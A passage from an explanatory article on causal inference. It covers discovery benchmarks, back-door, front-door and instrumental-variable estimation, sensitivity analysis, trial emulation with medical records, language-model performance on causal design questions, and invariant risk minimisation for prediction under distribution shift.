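| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
| LiNGAM for repeated measurements | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| Granger causality | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.575 | 0.052 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD (neural) | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
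| DYNOTEARS | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |

Cross-correlation, which measures how strongly an action correlates with each item in later quarters, scored 0.824 and beat all the discovery methods. But that score overstates how well it identified causes, because some items are labelled direct far more often than others. A ranking based only on how often an item is labelled direct for other actions, with no financial data, scores 0.860.

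The other two columns reduce this problem. For the middle one, Jonnalagedda and colleagues shifted each company's actions by at least five quarters, ran the method again and subtracted the new score. The shift preserves the differences between companies but destroys the timing. LiNGAM scored 0.643 on the shifted data, so most of its original 0.700 had nothing to do with what followed the actions. The last column ranks different actions for the same item. There, cross-correlation's lead over Granger causality, which tests whether one variable's past helps predict another, is small enough that it could be due to chance. These results suggest that the discovery methods added nothing to a simple correlation, but they don't show that correlation solved the problem.

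Jonnalagedda and colleagues then measured the properties of the data that could explain the failure.

- **Rare actions.** To detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation 80% of the time, their test needs an action to occur about 752 times. Forty of the 71 actions are rarer than that, and they account for 132 of the 222 direct pairs. The test detected 31% of direct pairs among the rarest quarter and 80% among the most common.
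- **Extreme values.** Even after the researchers had capped the most extreme figures, the top 1% of rows contributed between 27% and 76% of each item's total sum of squares. A few hundred unusual company reports can therefore dominate a regression.
- **Slow change.** Revenue and the four balance-sheet items move almost like random walks, in which each value is the last one plus a random step. Successive quarters then provide much less independent information than their number suggests.
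- **Simultaneous actions.** A typical action shares its quarter with another action by the same company 89% of the time. If two actions always come together, no method can separate their effects.

These problems explain why many real effects are hard to see, but not why the methods also failed to reject false ones, so Jonnalagedda and colleagues ran another test on the items that record flows, such as income. If the expert graph is right and complete, an action that does not directly affect an item should be independent of it once the item's direct causes are fixed. The researchers took those causes from the expert graph, which avoided the hardest part of causal discovery. The score should have risen, but it fell from 0.647 to 0.533.

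Holding the other causes fixed roughly halved the estimated effects of the direct pairs, largely because companies had taken several actions in the same quarter. Between 64% and 83% of the misleading associations remained. The expert graph may be missing an arrow or a common cause that links those actions and items, or the tests may be too crude. Firm size is an unlikely explanation, since a confounder would have to be 11 times as strong as firm size to remove the typical false association.

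The benchmark's labels are a weak point because they record what the three annotators thought plausible, and all three agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. Their disagreement can explain only a few of the surviving associations, but errors that all three shared would not show up as disagreement.

### Use in practice

Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on causal discovery from major machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. About 62% used some real data, but 80% of the real datasets had 20 variables or fewer. Of the papers with real data, 35% used only the protein-signalling measurements. Fewer than one in ten tested whether a learned graph could predict the results of new interventions. When a real dataset included interventions, 89% of studies did not use them for this test.

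Scientists in other fields use the methods more cautiously than those papers might suggest. According to Brouillard and colleagues, Earth scientists mostly use causal discovery to choose inputs for prediction models or to compare climate models. They also check whether a graph agrees with physical laws, knowing that this check can favour graphs that match what they already believe.

In medicine, *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research* (2026) found 72 studies among 2,296 records. Mental health and chronic diseases were the most common subjects, with 19 studies each. The studies usually aimed to find the causes of a disease, and only one worked on a tool to support doctors' decisions. Thirty-two studies acknowledged that unmeasured confounding could affect their results, but FCI, which allows for hidden confounders, and a hybrid of FCI and greedy search each appeared in only ten.

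Six of the medical studies used NOTEARS. Medical records mix units such as kilograms, years and millimetres of mercury, so the arrows NOTEARS infers can depend on the choice of units. Rescaling the variables to equal variance avoids this, but it also removes the differences in variance behind the method's best results on simulated data.

The review lists no validation for 50 of the 72 studies. Four checked their graph on an independent dataset, and others asked experts or tested whether the graph stayed the same when they resampled the data. One study used a more direct check, comparing several algorithms on a placebo treatment whose true effect was known to be zero, and found that the algorithms did better with guidance from experts.

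## Estimating the size of an effect without an experiment

Discovery methods make so many mistakes on real data that researchers who want to measure an effect usually draw the causal graph themselves, from what they know about the subject. They then use the graph to work out which calculation on observational data, if any, gives the result of an intervention.

### The back-door formula

In 1986 British doctors published a comparison of two ways of removing kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery and treatment B used a small puncture. B looked better overall, but A did better for both sizes of stone:

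| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because doctors mostly used A on large stones, which are harder to treat. Stone size Z affects both the treatment X and the outcome Y, so the joint distribution is

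P(Z, X, Y) = P(Z) · P(X | Z) · P(Y | X, Z).

The intervention do(X = A) removes the factor P(X | Z). Adding up over the stone sizes z then gives the back-door adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X = A)) = Σ P(Y | X = A, Z = z) · P(Z = z).

Everything on the right-hand side can come from the records. The ordinary success rate combines the same two rates for A, but weights them by the mix of stones among patients who received A, only 25% of whom had small stones. Among all 700 patients, 51% did. The adjusted success rates are:

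- Treatment A: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 83%
- Treatment B: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 78%

By coincidence, these are almost exactly the unadjusted figures swapped. The same formula gives the 25% and 40% survival rates for the hypothetical drug in the first section.

In larger graphs, Pearl's back-door criterion identifies suitable sets of variables to adjust for. Such a set must contain no descendant of X and must block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. The direct causes of X always meet the criterion, if they have been measured.

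We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether to adjust for Z. Suppose the table were the same, but the doctors had recorded the size of the largest fragment left after treatment instead of the size of the original stone. The treatment would then affect Z, and holding Z fixed would hide part of the treatment's effect. If nothing confounded the choice of treatment, the unadjusted rates would be correct and B would be the better treatment.

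### Why not adjust for everything?

Adjusting for every available variable may seem the cautious choice, but it can create bias where there was none. Suppose vitamins have no effect on illness. Anxious people take more vitamins and see their doctor more often. Frail people also see their doctor more often, and they fall ill more. Nobody has measured anxiety or frailty, and the equations are:

- vitamins = anxiety + noise
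- visits = anxiety + frailty
- illness = frailty + noise

Anxiety, frailty and the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Vitamins and illness are uncorrelated, so a regression of illness on vitamins alone correctly gives an effect of 0. Adding visits to the regression changes the estimate to −1/3, so vitamins appear to prevent illness. This happens because visits are a collider. Among people with the same number of visits, those who take more vitamins tend to be more anxious and less frail.

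In this example, all the visits could have happened before anyone took a vitamin, so adjusting only for variables that precede the treatment is not a safe rule either. It does prevent the more common mistake of adjusting for something the treatment affects.

### Overlap, and weighting by the probability of treatment

The back-door formula needs a success rate for each treatment at each stone size. If surgeons had never used B on large stones, the records could not supply one of the four rates. The overlap condition rules this out by requiring that

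0 < P(X = A | Z = z) < 1

for every z that occurs in the population. Adjusting for more variables makes hidden confounding less likely, but it also divides the patients into narrower groups, some of which may contain only one treatment.

Many estimators compute the adjusted rate. One of them, inverse probability weighting, counts each patient 1/p times, where p is the probability that a patient with that stone size would receive the treatment this patient received. For n patients, the estimate is

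(1/n) · Σ Yᵢ / P(X = A | Zᵢ),

where the sum runs over the patients who received A. Of the 357 patients with small stones, 87 received A, so each of them counts for 357/87 ≈ 4.10 patients. Each of the 263 with large stones counts for 343/263 ≈ 1.30. The 81 and 192 successes become about 332 and 250, and 582 of 700 is 83%, as before.

With many variables, researchers usually use regression to estimate the probability of treatment given those variables, called the propensity score. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if holding the variables fixed removes confounding, holding this score fixed does too. Weighting patients by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received becomes unstable when some probabilities are small. A patient who had a 1% chance of their treatment counts as 100 people, and a few such patients can dominate the result. Researchers often limit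 the weights, which adds some bias, or drop these patients, which changes the population the estimate describes.

### When nobody has measured the confounder

Sometimes an effect is identifiable even though the confounder is hidden. Suppose smoking X causes cancer Y only by depositing tar M in the lungs, and a hidden gene affects both smoking and cancer but not tar. The effect of smoking on tar has no confounder. The effect of tar on cancer does, because the path M ← X ← gene → Y is open, but holding X fixed blocks it. Combining the two effects gives the front-door formula:

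P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) · Σₓ′ P(Y | m, x′) · P(x′).

In a linear version, let X = gene + noise, M = X/2 + noise and Y = M + gene + noise, where the gene and the noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.5, but a regression of Y on X gives a slope of 1. A regression of M on X gives a slope of 0.5, and a regression of Y on both M and X gives a coefficient of 1 for M. Multiplying these last two numbers gives 0.5, the true effect. Few real problems suit the method, because it fails if X affects Y other than through M or if the hidden variable also affects M.

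Researchers more often look for an instrumental variable, something that changes the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, take an example from political science. People who vote in one election are more likely to vote in the next, but this may only show that some people are keener voters. In 2007 a large American mailing programme sent letters to randomly chosen households before municipal elections. The letters Z can serve as an instrument for the effect of voting in November, X, on voting in the January primary, Y, if three conditions hold:

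- **Relevance:** the letters change how many people vote in November.
- **Exclusion:** the letters affect January's turnout only through November's.
- **Independence:** nothing that affects turnout also affects who gets a letter, which randomisation ensures.

The estimate is Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(X, Z). Suppose, using invented figures, that the letters raise turnout from 30% to 40% in November and from 20% to 21.5% in January. If no one stays at home because of a letter, the letters changed the behaviour of 10% of people in November, and the extra 1.5 points in January must come from them. For these people, voting in November raised the chance of voting in January by 1.5/10, or 15 percentage points. Economists call this a local average treatment effect (LATE), and it may differ from the effect on people who always vote or never do. The same calculation can estimate the effect of following a diet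 from the effect of being told to follow it.

Dividing by the effect on the treatment also magnifies any violation of the exclusion condition. The letters raised November's turnout by ten points, so if they directly added half a point to January's turnout, the estimate would be 5 points too high. If they had raised November's turnout by only one point, the same half point would make the estimate 50 points too high.

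An instrument can arise without an experiment. Sawarni and colleagues describe a study of whether growing up with sisters changes men's views on women's rights. The share of sisters is not random, because parents may keep having children until they have a boy or a girl, but the sex of the next-younger sibling is roughly random. The study used that sibling's sex as its instrument, assuming that it affects men's views only through the overall share of sisters.

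### What the do-calculus guarantees

Pearl published a general method for such problems in 1995. The do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting a formula that contains do(...). Each rule applies when a d-separation holds in an altered copy of the graph:

1. Add or drop an observation of Z if Z and Y are d-separated.
2. Replace do(Z = z) with the observation Z = z if Z and Y are d-separated once the arrows out of Z are gone.
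3. Drop do(Z = z) if Z and Y are d-separated once the arrows into Z are gone.

Each rule also covers formulas with other interventions and observations, which rule 3 allows only under an extra proviso. For the kidney stones, the derivation starts from

P(Y | do(X = A)) = Σ P(Y | do(X = A), z) · P(z | do(X = A)).

Stone size blocks the only back-door path, so rule 2 turns the first factor into P(Y | X = A, z). Treatment does not affect the original size of a stone, so rule 3 turns the second factor into P(z). The result is the back-door formula.

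In 2006 Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta, and separately Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, proved that the rules of the do-calculus are complete. If no sequence of them removes every do, then the graph and the observational distribution do not determine the effect, and estimating it requires measuring another variable, running an experiment or making a further assumption. The calculus finds no formula for the graph with the election letters, so the instrumental estimate depends on an assumption outside the graph, that no letter keeps anyone from voting. Conclusions from the calculus hold only if the graph is correct.

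### Several graphs, several effects

When a discovery algorithm has found only a Markov equivalence class, each graph in it may imply a different effect. For the family of mice, the class contains three graphs:

| Graph | Father's weight on child's | Father's weight on mother's | Child's weight on grandchild's |
|---|---|---|---|
| F ← G → M (true) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| F → G → M | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| M → G → F | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

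Each entry is the change in the second weight, in grams, for each gram added to the first. In the second graph, adding weight to the father would change the gene and therefore the mother's weight, which adds to the effect on the child. We can conclude from the data alone that each gram added to the child adds one gram to the grandchild, and that each gram added to the father adds either 0.5 or 0.75 grams to the child.

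In 2009, Marloes Maathuis and others published IDA, a method that computes such sets of possible effects for linear systems. It calculates the effect of X once for each possible set of direct causes of X, adjusting for that set, and doesn't need to list every graph. The smallest of these effects, ignoring signs, is a lower bound on the size of the true effect, provided the equivalence class is correct and there are no hidden confounders.

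### Smoking and the missing confounder

In the 1950s many studies found that smokers had far more lung cancer than non-smokers, but nobody could assign people to smoke for decades. Ronald Fisher, who had pioneered the randomised experiment, suspected that a genetic trait made people both smoke and develop cancer. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, he complained that further research had mostly repeated the same kind of observation. The complaint had some merit, since repeating a confounded study does not remove the confounding.

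Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, answered such critics in 1959 by asking how strong the hidden factor would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless and the factor multiplies the risk of cancer by r. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers have the factor, smokers' risk relative to non-smokers' is

(1 + p₁(r − 1)) / (1 + p₀(r − 1)),

which cannot exceed p₁/p₀ however large r is. According to Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers about 60 times. The factor would therefore have to be at least 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. If more than one non-smoker in 60 had it, that would be impossible, because more than 100% of heavy smokers would need it. Cornfield and colleagues argued that nobody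 could suggest a plausible candidate.

They also answered the objection that the people who joined the studies were unusual. If the smokers who joined had started out in worse health, their death rate should have moved towards that of non-smokers as the study went on. Instead, the association grew stronger. Zwahlen points out that no single study ended the dispute, and that the case rested on comparing how well each explanation fitted all the evidence.

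Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding turned the argument into a general formula in 2017. For a relative risk RR above 1, the E-value is

RR + √(RR · (RR − 1)).

The E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain an entire association. For a risk ratio of 9, the E-value is about 17.5, so a confounder would be just strong enough if it raised the risk of the outcome 17.5-fold and were 17.5 times as common among the treated. A confounder with a weaker link to either the treatment or the outcome would need a stronger link to the other, and neither link could be below 9. A related method, Rosenbaum's analysis for matched pairs, calculates how far the odds of treatment could differ between two people with the same recorded characteristics before a study's conclusion would no longer hold. Both methods measure how much hidden confounding a result can withstand, but a researcher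 still has to judge whether that much is likely.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

By the 1990s many observational studies had found less heart disease among women taking hormones after the menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis that found relative risks of 0.70 for oestrogen alone and 0.66 for oestrogen with progestin. Both associations are much weaker than the one between smoking and lung cancer. Inverting 0.70 gives 1.43, which has an E-value of only 2.2, so a moderate confounder such as wealth or healthy habits might have explained the association.

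The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined hormones or a placebo. In 2002 it reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 for heart disease, meaning a rate 29% higher with the hormones (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, according to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*.

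Much of the conflict came from how long the women had been taking hormones when they were studied, and had little to do with wealth or habits. *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains that in the trials the risk of a heart attack rose in the first years of treatment and later fell. The observational studies compared women who were already taking hormones with women who were not. Most of the users were past the period of higher risk, and women who had died of a heart attack in their first year on hormones were missing from the group. When analysts divided the women in the initiative's separate observational study by how long they had taken hormones, the results for heart disease agreed with the trial's.

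The trial's relative risks also rose with time since menopause. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives them as 0.89 for women less than 10 years past menopause, 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it, and 1.71 for those 20 or more years past it, although these subgroup estimates are less certain than the overall result. Most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, unlike most users in ordinary practice. The trial and the observational studies therefore partly covered different groups of women.

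A safer approach, called target trial emulation, is to write down the trial one would like to run, then imitate it using existing records. Hernán, Alonso and colleagues did this in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, using the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running American survey. They treated its records as a series of trials, each comparing women who were just starting hormones with eligible women who were not, and their estimates were close to those of the Women's Health Initiative.

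### Imitating drug trials with insurance records

A project called RCT-DUPLICATE tested this approach on 32 drug trials. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, report that the team used three American databases of insurance claims and compared patients who were starting different drugs. They matched patients on propensity scores computed from more than 100 characteristics, and registered each analysis plan before comparing outcomes. The hazard ratios for five of the trials illustrate the range of results:

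| Trial | Condition | Trial result | Records, unadjusted | Records, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| EMPA-REG | diabetes | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| HORIZON-PFT | osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| IMPACT | chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Adjustment brought the estimate closer to the trial's in all five cases, but not always close enough. The SAVOR-TIMI trial compared a drug with a placebo. Doctors don't prescribe placebos, so the team used patients on older, much cheaper drugs as the comparison group, and expected differences in income, which insurance claims record poorly, to distort the comparison. In IMPACT, patients had to stop their usual treatment on entering the trial, which patients in ordinary care seldom do. Stopping can itself bring on attacks.

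The correlation between the trials' results and the adjusted estimates was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. However, the team devised the measure of closeness after seeing the results, and removing one or two unusual trials moved the overall correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. The team had also chosen trials whose main confounders insurance records could capture, so the effects of drugs in general may be harder to estimate.

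To check further for hidden confounding, the team looked at 35 outcomes for which the drugs' effect, or lack of one, was already well known. The estimates from the records matched the known result for 83% of them. Two of the 32 trials were still running when the team did its analysis, so nobody could have adjusted the method to fit their results. For these two, the team estimated hazard ratios of 0.91 and 1.35 from the records, and the trials later reported 0.98 and 1.28.

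Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, examined the disagreements in 29 of the pairs. Three features of the trials accounted for nearly all the variation beyond chance: treatment that began in hospital, where insurance claims do not record drugs; a requirement that patients stop an existing treatment; and drug effects that appeared late, after many patients in ordinary care had stopped taking the drug. If this is right, many of the failures occurred because the trial and the analysis of records estimated different effects, and hidden confounding played a smaller part. But the team chose the three features from ten candidates using only 29 pairs, so the explanation may fit these pairs better than others.

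Agreement is weaker across a wider range of studies. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of imitations and trials from 49 studies, nearly all of drugs. The correlation between the paired estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close imitations. On average the imitations were off by 3%, with no consistent direction of error, but 31% of their estimates fell outside the trial's 95% confidence interval. These studies may also overstate the agreement, because only 17 of the 49 had a publicly available protocol, and researchers who know a trial's result can choose, or publish, the analysis that matches it.

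Individual observational studies can have large errors even when their estimates are accurate on average. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* draws on 29 earlier reviews of drug research, which did not require the observational studies to imitate a trial. The typical observational estimate was again close to the trials', but in 17.6% of comparisons the two kinds of study differed significantly and found effects in opposite directions.

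### Can a language model choose the design?

Much of this work is choosing and justifying a design, which language models might do. Sawarni and colleagues built their benchmark to measure that skill separately from the arithmetic. It has 174 questions about real datasets, taken from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, a model has to name the design, treatment, outcome, variables to adjust for and exact quantity to estimate, then calculate that quantity.

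Besides back-door adjustment and instrumental variables, the questions cover two other common designs. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change over time in an untreated group from the change in a treated one, assuming that both groups would have changed equally without the treatment. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above a cutoff, such as the 50% of votes that wins an election, with cases just below it.

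Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models:

| Design | Questions | Median error of the estimate | Right design | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-door adjustment | 40 | 4.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 50.1% | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 9.7% | 94.0% | 59.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 21.0% | 95.5% | 11.4% |
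| All (with one randomised trial) | 174 | 13.5% | 81.0% | 37.9% |

The 37.9% makes the model look worse than it was. In 28 of the 44 discontinuity questions, it labelled the effect at the cutoff a local average treatment effect (LATE), the term for instrumental variables, where the benchmark's answer was "conditional average treatment effect". Many economists use the word "local" for both. Another 24 errors came from one textbook example about home visits to infants, which the model treated as a randomised trial. The original programme was a randomised trial, but the teaching version leaves out part of the treated group to create confounding. Over all questions, 83.3% of the model's estimates fell within the reference answer's confidence interval, and only two were significant in the wrong direction.

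Other mistakes were more serious. The model left out necessary adjustment variables in 42 cases and included harmful ones, such as variables that the treatment affects, in 10. It also missed the instrument in the study of sisters and proposed ordinary adjustment instead.

Earlier language models have done poorly at choosing confounders. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked them to pick out the confounders in a heart drug study for which experts had published lists. The models labelled the experts' choices as confounders only slightly more often than other variables, and their answers changed with the order of the options.

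Newer agents have a similar difficulty when they can run their own experiments. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents investigate simulated systems whose variables have no meaningful names. In the linear systems, 94.4% of the traceable errors came from how the agents designed their experiments, and the rest from how they drew conclusions from the results.

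## Prediction when the data distribution changes

Many prediction problems do not require knowing the size of any causal effect. A hospital may want to predict which patients are likely to return within a month, whatever the reason. Correlations are good enough for this if the model is used only in that hospital, but some of them may change in a different one. Many causal researchers have argued that a model used in a different hospital should therefore use only the direct causes of the outcome, because the mechanism that links them to the outcome should be the same in both places.

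### The worst-case guarantee

A theorem supports this argument. In the form given by Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, it concerns all the distributions Q that somebody could produce by setting the features from outside, to any values, without touching the equation for the target Y. Among all predictors f, the one that uses Y's true equation solves

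min over f of [ max over Q of E_Q(error of f) ].

In words, each predictor has some distribution on which it does worst, and the causal predictor has the best worst case.

The earlier example with Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1, shows why. Suppose we predict Y with b·X1 + c·X2. If c is not 0, setting X2 to a large enough value makes the average squared error as large as we like. If c is 0 but b is not 1, setting X1 to a large enough value does the same. The only remaining choice is to predict Y = X1, which has an average squared error of 1 in every environment.

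The guarantee requires that the features include every direct cause of Y and that the new environment differ from the old one only through interventions on the features. It no longer applies if Y's mechanism changes or if the distribution of an unmeasured cause of Y changes. Even when it applies, it concerns only the worst case, and the environment where a model is used may be much milder.

### How large a shift has to be

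In the same example, the best prediction from both features, 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, has half the mean squared error of the cause-only prediction. Its error is half of Y's noise minus half of X2's noise.

Now suppose that X2 is a laboratory measurement, and that the new hospital has a cruder instrument, so the noise in X2 has variance v. The error of the two-feature prediction becomes (1 + v)/4:

| Variance v of the noise in X2 | Error using X1 and X2 | Error using X1 alone |
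|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 1 |

The cause-only predictor has the lower error only if the noise variance v exceeds 3, more than triple its original value. If the instrument instead reads too high by a constant t, the other predictor's error is 0.5 + t²/4, so the cause-only predictor has the lower error when t is above about 1.4. A change in the distribution of X1 does not affect either predictor's error.

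The better choice also depends on whether the user wants to limit the average error or the error at the worst hospital. If one new hospital in ten has v = 9 and the rest have v = 1, the two-feature prediction has an average error of 0.7, which is still lower than the error of 1 from X1 alone. Someone who wants to limit the error at the worst hospital would use X1 alone.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

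Many models predict a cause from its effects, which *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls anticausal prediction. The paper's example is recognising handwritten digits, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Medical diagnosis is often anticausal too, since diseases cause symptoms.

In causal prediction, P(Y | X) is the mechanism. If only the input distribution changes (covariate shift), the relation the model has to learn stays the same. The model may still need retraining, because a simple curve that fits well where the old data were dense can be wrong where the new data lie.

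In anticausal prediction the mechanism is P(X | Y), and P(Y | X) also depends on how common each value of Y is. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, and 10% of other patients do. When 10% of all patients have flu, the probability that a feverish patient has it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09) = 47%. In an epidemic in which half of the patients have flu, it is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05) = 89%. A model trained before the epidemic would be badly wrong, but correcting it takes only the new share of flu patients, P′(Y), and Bayes' rule:

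P′(Y | X) ∝ P(X | Y) · P′(Y).

The causal direction also matters for semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled cases improve the estimate of P(X). In causal prediction, the principle of independent mechanisms implies that P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), so the unlabelled cases should not help. They can help in anticausal prediction. For example, if unlabelled images of digits fall into ten clusters, one labelled image from each cluster may be almost enough to classify the rest.

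Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against other researchers' published results. Among 26 classification datasets, unlabelled cases did not significantly improve prediction in the three they judged causal, but helped in several they judged anticausal or confounded. Among 31 regression datasets, unlabelled cases reduced the error in all seven anticausal ones (p = 0.016, the smallest value the test can give for seven datasets) but usually made little difference in the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgement, although they sorted the regression datasets before the analysis. Nine causal regression datasets are also too few to rule out a small benefit. Janzing and Schölkopf (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, later proved a version of the claim for a simple model in which the output always rises with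 the input. In that model, unlabelled data help exactly when the input distribution and the function are not independent, in a sense the paper defines.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Choosing the direct causes from a list of features makes no sense for a photograph, because pixels do not cause one another. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed a way to learn suitable features from the raw data. In their example, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier may learn to recognise grass. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, that variation is a reason to discard the link between grass and cows and rely on the animal's shape, whose link to its name does not vary.

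Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a network into a part Φ that turns the input into features and a classifier w that makes a prediction from them. It minimises

Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e,

where Rₑ is the average error in environment e. The condition is weaker than the one in invariant causal prediction, the method for finding causes that compares residuals between environments. Suppose the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction would reject X1, because the residuals differ. IRM would keep it, because the best prediction from X1 is Y = X1 in both. The best weight on X2 rises from 10/11 to 20/21, so IRM rules out predicting from both.

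Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a second training problem at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier as multiplication by w = 1 and minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

If scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero, and the objective adds a penalty weighted by λ.

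Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, which contains handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label is whether the digit is 5 or higher, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. In training, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, compared with 75% for shape, so a model trained in the ordinary way relies on colour and fails in the test environment.

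Later work found IRM unreliable even on this problem. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reports that the original version works only if the penalty λ jumps at the right point in training, although a standard rescaling step inside the network makes it more reliable. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ordinary training on another coloured version of the digits. Converting the images to grey solved the problem perfectly, but this requires knowing in advance that colour is the misleading feature.

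### Why it can fail

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM with unlimited data. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation of "environmental" features to the label varies. When the input is a linear mixture of the features, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise it relies on environmental features.

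For example, let A and B measure two properties of the background, each with noise of variance 1. In the first environment, A averages 2 for cows and −2 for camels, and B averages 1 and −1. In the second, A and B swap these averages. Neither property has a stable relation to the animal, but A + B averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both environments, so IRM would accept it even though it describes only the background. A third environment with different averages would usually rule this out, but with three background properties, IRM would accept another combination.

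Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, when there are too few environments, a predictor using only environmental features can have a lower training error than the best invariant one, so better optimisation would not help. For nonlinear mixtures, they show that a predictor can almost perfectly satisfy the penalised objective and agree with the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one in an environment that is different enough. If the correlations reverse there, it gets almost every prediction wrong. Several proposed replacements for IRM share these failures. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that IRMv1 can miss simple invariances that the ideal objective would capture, and can do worse than ordinary training.

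### Ordinary training on image benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of IRM's four inventors, compared it with rival methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built DomainBed, which trains nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. DomainBed trains on all but one environment and tests on the one left out. They trained 45,900 networks and concluded that ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data, did as well as any of the alternatives when carefully done.

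| Dataset | Best earlier published accuracy | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Part of the lead in the table comes from using a larger network than most earlier papers did. The comparison inside DomainBed is fairer because every algorithm had the same networks and 20 random choices of settings. In that comparison, no algorithm was consistently better than ordinary training.

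Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that some earlier papers did not explain how they chose settings such as λ in IRM. Nobody can tune these settings on the new environment, because by assumption there are no data from it. Without an explanation, readers could not rule out that the test data had been used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings.

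### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt directly tested the choice of features on tables whose columns have familiar meanings. Their 16 tasks include predicting income, unemployment, diabetes, voting and death in hospital. Each dataset covers several environments, which in the diabetes task are defined by race.

The researchers sorted the features of each task with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A broader group of "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly affect the target, or that both affect it and respond to it. For five tasks they also identified anticausal features, which the target affects. In the diabetes task, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet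 were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes change their habits and insulin can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anticausal.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
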